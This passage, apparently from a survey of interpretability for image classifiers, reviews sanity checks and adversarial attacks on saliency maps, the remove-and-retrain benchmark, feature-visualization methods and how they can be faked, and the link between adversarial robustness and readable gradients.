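*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that the maps from some attribution methods looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector. An edge detector is a standard image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no network and no training data. The paper introduced two tests that an edge detector would fail.

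The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages from the output downwards, until no trained weights were left. They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others. For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their labels should differ from the map for a network trained on the correct labels. They ran this test on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

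They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two were rank correlations between pixels, one using signed values and the other using absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. Comparing a gradient map with a random one gives a score of about zero on all four.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. In the first test, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. For an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a random one. In the second test, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still marked most of a digit as evidence for its class.

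Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird in one photograph stayed visible after several stages of randomization, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The formula multiplies the gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the bird can stay visible even if the gradients are noise. The measure also mattered for Grad-CAM, whose ImageNet maps changed about as little by SSIM as those of the two methods that failed.

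Guided Grad-CAM's failure weakens the evidence from the user studies that supported it, because the fine detail in its pictures comes from a calculation that barely depends on what the network has learned.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why this happens. When a layer of random filters is applied to an image patch, about half the filters give a positive product with the patch and become active, and the rectifier switches off the rest. Each active filter looks like static but leans slightly towards the patch, because their product is positive. The average of many active filters therefore resembles the patch.

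Ordinary backpropagation multiplies each active filter by the weight that connects it to the class score. In a random network these weights are negative as often as positive, so what the active filters have in common cancels and the map is noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the common part adds up and the map becomes an approximate copy of the input image, whichever class is chosen. Nie and colleagues estimated that a layer of small colour filters needs at most about a thousand filters to produce a good copy. They also showed that the deconvnet behaves similarly once the network has max pooling, which agrees with the earlier finding that its sharpness depended on the recorded pooling positions. In a trained VGG-16, maps from both methods stayed almost the same when the researchers switched to a randomly chosen class.

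Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance to edge detection with an even simpler network, which slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, applies a rectifier and adds up the results. Each pixel affects nine filter positions, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights at those positions where the filter is active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active positions is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The saliency map of an untrained convolutional network can therefore outline objects, even with a method that uses the unmodified gradient.

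### Attacks that change the map and keep the answer

A year before the sanity checks, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had turned the methods of robustness research on the maps. Their attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximize D( I(x), I(x + δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class

where I is the saliency map and D measures how different two maps are. They tried three versions of D. One lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third concentrates importance in a region the attacker chooses.

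The search resembles projected gradient descent and takes 300 small steps in the direction of the sign of D's gradient. The map is itself a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate the network twice, but the second derivative of a rectifier is zero wherever it exists. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the rectifiers with a smooth approximation while computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network. BPDA later used a similar substitution.

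They attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on the SqueezeNet network and repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. The maps came from input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. Even random noise that changed each pixel by at most 8 levels on the 256-level brightness scale changed the maps substantially. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed the same. Deliberate attacks were far more effective, although integrated gradients were the most robust of the three methods. In one example, the network still recognized a trailer truck after the attack, but all three maps highlighted a cloud above it.

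The overlap figure exaggerates how fragile the maps would look to a person. A thousand pixels is about 2% of a typical ImageNet input, so bright points that move by a single pixel count as lost. Ghorbani and colleagues noted that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The movement of the centre of mass corresponded best to what people see, and by that measure too, the deliberate attacks changed the maps much more than noise did.

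Influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most, were also vulnerable. On a classifier of roses and sunflowers, an attack with the same budget left an average of only two of the five most influential training images in the top five.

To explain the effect, Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a model that applies one curved function to a weighted sum of the pixels. An attack can change a pixel's importance by an amount that grows with the number of pixels, much as in Goodfellow's linear argument. But every pixel's importance changes by the same factor, so a map of relative importance does not change. An attacker can move importance from a truck to a cloud only if the direction of the network's gradient changes with the input.

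### Curvature and a smoothing remedy

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, analysed that change of direction, after demonstrating a more precise attack. For a target map hᵗ of their choice, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the saliency map, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two terms. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and made another photograph's map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each. No image changed class, and the output typically moved by about 0.001. They set no fixed budget, but the changes were hardly visible. Guided backpropagation was one of the six, so a map that barely responds to the network's weights can still respond to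 tiny changes in the image.

All the images that receive the same score as x form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at x is perpendicular to that surface. The attacker moves along the surface, which keeps the score constant, to a point where the gradient has a different direction. The more the surface curves, the more the gradient turns for a given step. On a circle of radius 10, a step of 0.5 turns the perpendicular by about 3 degrees, while on a circle of radius 0.5 the same step turns it by about 57 degrees. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

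Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the network by replacing each rectifier with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches a rectifier as β grows. They proved that the normalized gradient changes by at most the product of β, the distance moved along the surface, and a constant that depends on the weights. Lowering β therefore limits how much an attacker can change the normalized gradient.

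Their remedy computes the map on a copy of the classifier that uses softplus functions with a β of about 1, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images. They also attacked the smoothed maps directly, as an opponent who knew about the defense would, and found them much harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. They proved that the two methods are equivalent for a single-layer network and a particular noise distribution.

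Like SmoothGrad, softplus smoothing explains a different function from the one that classifies the images. Attacks on the classifier's predictions still target the original ReLU network, with all its kinks.

### Removing the important pixels and retraining

The usual deletion tests are meant to measure whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network, which the sanity checks and attacks do not measure. But Sundararajan and colleagues' objection about images with holes applied to these tests. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which addresses the objection by retraining. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and records its accuracy. If the ranking was good, the new network should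 do badly.

Retraining makes a large difference. A ResNet-50, another standard classifier, scored 76.68% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When Hooker and colleagues erased a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the network had not been trained on images like these.

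The table gives accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed, averaged over five networks. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. Birdsnap and Food 101 are collections of bird and food photographs.

| Ranking used to remove pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
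| Input gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |

All three basic methods did worse than chance and worse than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring the gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, produced by far the best rankings.

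The bad result arose partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted among the least important. When they squared the values first, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, all three basic methods did slightly better than chance. Simonyan and colleagues had used absolute values in 2013, so their original maps would probably also have done slightly better than chance.

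The layout of the removed pixels also matters. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so erasing scattered ones loses little information, while the two successful variants tended to erase whole objects. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when integrated gradients or guided backpropagation was used to select the pixels, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. The paper suggested that smooth maps might have an advantage, and smoothing its own method's maps did improve their score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raised a different problem. The new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, for example by recognising a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

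### Replies to the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had biased the randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map of a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

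They built tasks in which the saliency maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a certain group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this test. The input gradient also passed.

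Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. It is still enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model. It doesn't contradict the theory of Nie and colleagues, whose theorem concerns random weights. A trained network can filter out parts of an image before the signal reaches the top, and guided backpropagation would then probably redraw only the rest. Yona and Greenfeld thought that a carefully run sanity check might be too easy to pass to tell useful methods apart, and they did not conclude that guided backpropagation is a good method.

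In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to using the randomization test to rank methods. The test ranked input gradients and integrated gradients above guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, but in their own occlusion test, which covers parts of a photograph with a blurred copy, the second pair predicted the network's reaction substantially better.

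They offered two reasons. First, the test favors noisy maps. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, so two patches of unrelated noise score close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A speckled gradient map therefore has an advantage over a clean one, regardless of what either shows about the network. Second, randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomizing one layer may hardly change the class scores.

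The second reason applies only while some trained layers remain, but Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps looked the same even after every layer had been randomized. Hooker's objection also applies to the occlusion test, since Binder and colleagues did not retrain the network, although blurred patches are less unusual inputs than grey ones. The criticism by Binder and colleagues is therefore convincing against using the randomization test to rank methods, but weaker against using it to reject a method whose maps stay the same even when the whole network is randomized.

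### Whether the map or the model is fragile

Ghorbani and colleagues took the disagreement between saliency maps before and after their attacks as a sign that the network was fragile, not that the attribution methods were broken. An input gradient describes the network's sensitivity at one image. The attack produces a different image, and the new map correctly gives the sensitivity there. The analysis by Dombrowski and colleagues supports this view, since the curvature is a property of the function that the network computes.

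The argument holds for the input gradient, because the gradient is exact by definition. It doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which changes the gradient with an added rule. It also leaves a problem for doctors who rely on the maps. Suppose two scans look identical and receive the same diagnosis with the same confidence, but their maps highlight different regions. Either the network reached the same answer in two ways, or its sensitivity at a single input doesn't explain the answer.

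*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) makes the second possibility more plausible. It proves that one can alter a model to have almost any gradient in the directions that lead away from realistic images, without changing its answers on those images. A saliency map can therefore show a network's gradient accurately but reveal little about how the network handles real photographs. But adversarial examples can also lie in those directions, so the gradients there still matter for understanding how the network can fail.

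If the instability comes from the network, removing it requires changing the network. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested this and named thermometer encoding as a candidate, but Athalye and colleagues broke that defence in 2018. Adversarial training is more promising. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that the gradient maps of robust networks follow the structures in the image much more closely than those of ordinary networks.

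### What later tests have settled

The finding about guided backpropagation on ordinary classifiers has held up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomization test and found that every method that doesn't modify the gradients responded to it. A 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, treats the failure of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as established. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects. Researchers still routinely run the weight test on new designs, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did for a vision transformer.

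Researchers have reached no comparable agreement on how to choose between the methods that pass. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accepts Yona and Greenfeld's argument and concludes that no check can validate a saliency method independently of the model and the task. ROAR remains widely used, but the 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a later benchmark, ROAD. This bias, which the CIFAR-10 experiment had suggested in 2021, casts doubt on some of the rankings published since.

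The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found that, in user studies, saliency maps can help people, make no difference or make them perform worse, depending on the task. When participants had to predict whether a model would be right, two studies found that the maps helped, two found that they did not, and a fifth found a benefit only for the model's wrong answers. There was better evidence that the maps help people detect bias in a model, as researchers had done using Grad-CAM on the classifier of doctors and nurses.

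## Feature visualization and the patterns it filters out

A smaller group of researchers, several of them at Google, continued to study what the parts of a network respond to. Like Simonyan and colleagues in 2013, they changed the pixels of an image step by step to raise an activation. They found, as Nguyen and colleagues had in 2014, that the images that activate a network most strongly are usually unreadable to people, so they restricted the search until it produced readable pictures. The restrictions also excluded patterns that the network responds to strongly, and researchers disagree about whether those patterns belong in a picture of what the network has learned.

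### DeepDream

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and gradually changed it towards what a classifier would call a banana. This worked poorly until they required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels. The improved images could reveal faults in training. For example, images for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

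They also started from ordinary photographs, chose a layer, and changed the image to strengthen whatever that layer already detected. The changes increased the sum of the layer's squared activations, so the most active units had the most influence. If part of a cloud slightly activated units that respond to birds, the first changes made it more birdlike. Those units then responded more strongly on the next pass, and repeated passes produced a detailed bird in the sky.

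Google released the code as DeepDream, and it became popular with artists. The method amplifies a whole layer at once, so its images reveal little about any single unit. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the later work on individual neurons as a continuation of the same research.

The main product of that work was "Feature Visualization", which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in the online journal Distill in November 2017. They called feature visualization and attribution the two major threads of interpretability research. Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method three years earlier, handled the article's peer review.

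The photographs that most strongly activate a unit contain many things besides the feature it responds to. Olah and Schubert argued that optimizing an image to activate the unit separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. The results were not always simple. For example, one unit in GoogLeNet responded to cats, foxes and cars.

### Where the noise comes from

When Olah and Schubert optimized an image to activate a unit, without restricting the image, they got high-frequency noise, meaning patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. If the optimization ran long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs also appeared, but the noise dominated.

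They did not fully understand the cause, but they traced an important part of it to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time. If a filter is three pixels wide, moves in steps of two and has equal weights, the pixels along a row alternately fall inside two filter positions and one. In two dimensions, a pixel can fall inside four positions while its diagonal neighbour falls inside only one, so the first pixel's gradient is four times as large. Repeatedly adjusting the image along such a gradient produces a checkerboard pattern.

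This explains the texture of the noise. The unit is still more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, so the noise is not a measurement error, and an attacker can use the difference in sensitivity.

Olah and Schubert wrote that the patterns "seem to be closely related to the phenomenon of adversarial examples". They found such images interesting, but thought that anyone who wants to know how a network works in real life has to "somehow move past them". They arranged all the existing methods on a scale from unrestricted optimization, which produces adversarial examples, to picking photographs from a dataset. Weak restrictions avoid misleading correlations but give images far removed from real use. Strengthening the restrictions makes the images realistic but may let the misleading correlations back in.

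### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to penalize high frequencies. A program can add a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image slightly after every step, which has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter reduces this damage a little because it preserves edges as it blurs.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The search then looks for an image x that activates the unit on average over the random transformations t:

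maximize E[f(t(x))]

Athalye and colleagues used the same average over random changes to attack randomized defences. In visualization, it is meant to remove patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, and Olah and Schubert found that even small random changes were very effective.

Learned priors are much stronger. Researchers train a second network to generate realistic images and search only among its outputs. This method produces the most photorealistic visualizations, but a viewer cannot easily tell which details come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

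The fourth remedy was the article's main technical contribution. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to alternation between adjacent pixels. Olah and Schubert let the optimizer adjust the waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z holds the adjustable strength of each wave, w is a fixed scale for each frequency, and F⁻¹ (the inverse Fourier transform) turns the waves back into pixels. In natural photographs, slow waves are much stronger than fast ones, so w is larger for slow waves, which gives all frequencies equal energy in z. The method also removes the correlations between colours, as measured on the training set.

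The scale also affects how fast the search changes each wave. If a wave has scale w and its gradient in the image is g, one step of plain gradient ascent changes the wave in proportion to w² · g. With a scale of 100 for a slow wave and 1 for a fast one, the same gradient moves the slow wave 10,000 times as far. This rescaling is called preconditioning. Olah and Schubert used Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step size separately and would bring the ratio down to about 100.

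For most of their images, they combined the Fourier method with random transformations. Each image took 2,560 steps, and at every step the program shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

### A filter or a faster search

The objection to these pictures is that they can leave out part of what a unit detects. If a unit responds strongly to a high-frequency pattern, it detects that pattern too, but a method that removes the pattern shows only what people can recognize. Someone looking at the pictures would not guess that an invisible change to a photograph could activate the same unit.

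Olah and Schubert offered a partial defence. Preconditioning changes only the route to the best possible images, because the quantity being maximized stays the same. They pointed out that the steepest direction depends on how distance is measured. Under the L-infinity norm, it is the sign of the gradient, the same step the fast gradient sign method takes, and it increases high frequencies. In the decorrelated Fourier space, the steepest direction contains fewer high frequencies. Both directions raise the same activation, and the network provides no basis for preferring either. On this view, searching pixel by pixel is a badly conditioned way to solve the problem, and the noise results from that choice.

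They found it hard to tell whether preconditioning only sped up the search or also filtered out some patterns. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was slow and had not settled on a different answer. But when they turned off every other restriction, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits the Fourier method with both suppressing adversarial noise and changing which solutions the search reaches.

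In practice the difference may be small. A search that stops after 2,560 steps will not show a pattern it approaches thousands of times more slowly than the others, even if more steps would eventually have produced it. The defence also applies only to preconditioning, because frequency penalties and random transformations change the quantity being maximized and are therefore filters by design.

Filtering is reasonable for studying what activates a unit in ordinary photographs if the patterns it removes have no effect in those photographs. Olah and Schubert described the patterns as ones "that don't occur in real life", but they did not test whether weaker versions of them in photographs affect the network's outputs.

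### Magnitude-constrained optimization

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the Fourier method failed on modern architectures however many transformations they added. They used it to make a picture for every ImageNet class from a vision transformer. These pictures had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs, unlike pictures from VGG, an older network. They suggested that in very deep models the method's bias toward low frequencies is too weak to suppress high ones. If so, that bias helped make the images from older networks clean, which supports describing it as a filter.

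The MACO method restricts the search further. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes every magnitude at the average for ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases, because people recognize objects mainly by phase. It needs two random changes, cropping and added noise, while the usual implementation of the 2017 method has ten.

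Fel and colleagues removed the parts of each method one after another on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The middle column gives the distance, measured inside the network, between the pictures and real photographs of the class.

| Method | Distance from real photographs | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 5.12 |
| MACO without its transparency mask | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| Also without cropping | 680.1 | 8.18 |
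| Also without noise | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method, complete | 673.3 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 12.4 |

The mask hides parts of the picture that the search hardly used. Removing the random transformations nearly quadrupled the class score under the Fourier method. The transformations therefore keep the search away from images that the network scores much higher, as well as speeding it up. These results come from a single network, but they directly measure how much the filters reduce activation to make images readable.

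The readable images did help people. Fel and colleagues showed 174 participants visualizations of a unit and two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Participants did better with MACO than with the 2017 method, whose pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures. Fel and colleagues also acknowledged that a visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, which MACO cannot do, to reveal some things about a model, including spurious features.

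### Circuits that fake a visualization

In the same year, another group showed that a network's visualizations can be completely unrelated to its behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, which first appeared in 2023, built a small circuit into a trained classifier. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They trained an extra unit E to output 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during a visualization. A new unit A then computes, in effect,

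A = ReLU(D − k·E) + ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term is zero and A behaves like the feather unit. During a visualization, E is 0, the second term is zero and the search draws a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 such a circuit. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was right 99.49% of the time. In another version, the visualizations showed the Mona Lisa.

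They also fooled the method without a trained detector. They added filters to a ResNet-50 and set the filters' threshold too high for any natural image to activate them. Visualizations exceed that threshold because they usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy did not change.

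Few people would have a reason to build such a network, so Geirhos and colleagues then examined an ordinary one. They made visualizations for the classes of Inception-V1, fed them back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, so a picture made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of pizza as to those of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third.

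They concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is good for the class pictures they tested, and it fits the suspicion that the search reaches high scores by activating the network in ways that photographs do not. The evidence is weaker for units in the middle of a network, since they tested only pictures for the last layer. Some mismatch in the early layers is harmless, because a picture can have different textures from a photograph and still show what a cat looks like, as a drawing does.

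### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a perfect visualization. Suppose a user has the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. If the user guesses the midpoint for every other image, each guess will be off by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because two networks can have the same extremes and differ almost everywhere else.

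The result even holds for linear functions of more than one input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the image that maximizes a linear classifier is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. The image shows the sign of each weight, which is all the fast gradient sign method uses, but not the weight's size. Without the sizes, a user cannot predict the classifier's score for a new photograph.

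The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, but trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and researchers usually look at several visualizations of a unit as well as photographs that activate it. The theorem therefore does not show that visualizations are useless. Geirhos and colleagues still recommended them for forming hypotheses, though not for confirming them. They advised combining visualizations with dataset photographs, but warned that this may not be enough either. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues had shown in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) that someone who controls the model can manipulate both kinds of evidence.

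### Manipulation without a visible circuit

An inspector who examined the architecture could notice a fooling circuit. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, removed that weakness by changing only the weights. A visualization starts from noise and passes through images unlike any photograph, so they retrained the network in that region alone. There, they pushed the unit's activation towards

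f(q) = C − (γ/2)‖qᵗ − q‖²

where q is the current image in the space being searched, qᵗ is the picture they wanted the search to produce, and C and γ are constants. The gradient of this function is γ(qᵗ − q), which points straight at the target from everywhere in the region. A second term in the training loss kept the activations on natural images close to their original values.

In a ResNet-50, they made the visualization for "wolf spider" show the fur and eyes of a Dalmatian, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Their most worrying example was a weapon detector that they had trained to label assault rifles as harmless. It was built on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Before the manipulation, the visualization of the relevant feature showed a rifle, which would have helped an auditor find the fault. Afterward it showed a penguin, and the detector still labeled every rifle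 as harmless.

The attacker has to know roughly where the visualization program starts its search, and Bareeva and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that the attack works against MACO. The attack is also easy to detect at present. After the attack, the photographs that most activated the rifle feature were still mostly the same, and none of the top 100 showed a penguin.

Both attacks are possible because training on photographs leaves a network's behaviour on other images largely unconstrained. Earlier work on attribution had shown that the same freedom lets one alter a model's gradients without changing its answers on realistic images.

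### Visualizations closer to photographs

Since 2025, researchers have mostly moved further towards realistic images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from real photographs, instead of maximizing an activation. This discourages repeated eyes or stripes. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.9% of the images VITAL made for its classes, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier method. VITAL also did best in a study with 58 people.

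The figures for the older methods depend heavily on the set-up. Fel and colleagues had reported that six other classifiers recognized between 82% and 97% of higher-resolution MACO pictures made for a similar network. VITAL's pictures imitate the activations of chosen photographs, so they are less likely to reveal anything those photographs do not contain.

Others use diffusion models, which generate realistic images by removing noise in stages. *DEXTER* (2025) reports an image-quality score of 0.94, compared with 0.37 for an early optimization method, but a score for image quality does not measure how well a picture describes the classifier. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the underlying conflict mathematically. They draw pictures from the distribution

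q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image and s(x) is the activation of the feature. With β at zero, the pictures are ordinary images that say nothing about the feature. As β rises, the feature becomes more active and the pictures become less natural. Zhou and colleagues prove that no other distribution with the same average activation stays closer to natural images. This makes the compromise explicit, but it settles the dispute over filtering by definition, since a pattern that natural images almost never contain has almost no chance of appearing, however strongly the network responds to it.

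Plain optimization still produces the noise that Olah and Schubert described. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares this noise to adversarial examples and removes it with Olah and Schubert's random transformations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) attributes much of the noise to convolutional layers.

Human judgement can also act as a filter. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) made images to excite a model's version of a face-responsive brain area. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection. Inspection is sensible for illustrating a known result, but when nobody knows what a unit detects, it favours whatever the researcher expects to see. The alternative is to change the network so that its images need less filtering. Fel and colleagues note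 that the noise appears less often in adversarially trained models.

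## Robust classifiers with readable gradients

Mądry and colleagues designed their version of adversarial training to make classifiers harder to fool. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), from a group at MIT that included Mądry, reported that this training also made input gradients easier to read. The group trained ordinary and robust versions of the same networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". They then plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of individual test images, after only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice.

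In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had mentioned in passing that filters were clearer after adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues also credited Ross and Doshi-Velez, who had penalized large gradients during training and obtained more readable gradients for digits and letters.

The attacks on the robust networks were readable too. Tsipras and colleagues ran projected gradient descent with much larger budgets than in training. On Restricted ImageNet they raised the L2 budget from 1 to 40, which typically changes each color value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by about a tenth of its range. On a robust network, the attack produced visible features of another class, and the result could often pass for a member of that class, whereas on an ordinary network it only added noise to the photograph. Carlini and Wagner had found that a stronger optimizer made such images less recognizable, but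 they had attacked an ordinarily trained network.

The robust networks were less accurate on ordinary images. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where Tsipras and colleagues used the same L-infinity budget for training and for the attack.

| Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
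| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Adversarial training did improve ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, particularly on MNIST. With the full training sets, it reduced it.

### A task where robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues explained the loss of accuracy using an artificial task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many weak features is a random number with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

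Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of each one matches the label only about 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who changes every feature by 0.06 can move the average to the other side of zero, and a classifier that relies on the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change cannot reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

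Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off. If a classifier's error on ordinary data is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so one that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

The arithmetic resembles Goodfellow's linear explanation, in which many small changes add up. Here, however, each small weight reflects real information about the label, so a classifier that ignored the weak features would make more mistakes on ordinary data. This is less certain for photographs. The proof depends on a task for which no classifier is both robust and highly accurate, but people may be both when they classify photographs. Tsipras and colleagues replied that networks might rely on weak features even if a robust and accurate classifier exists.

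### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such weak features in real images. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

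E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

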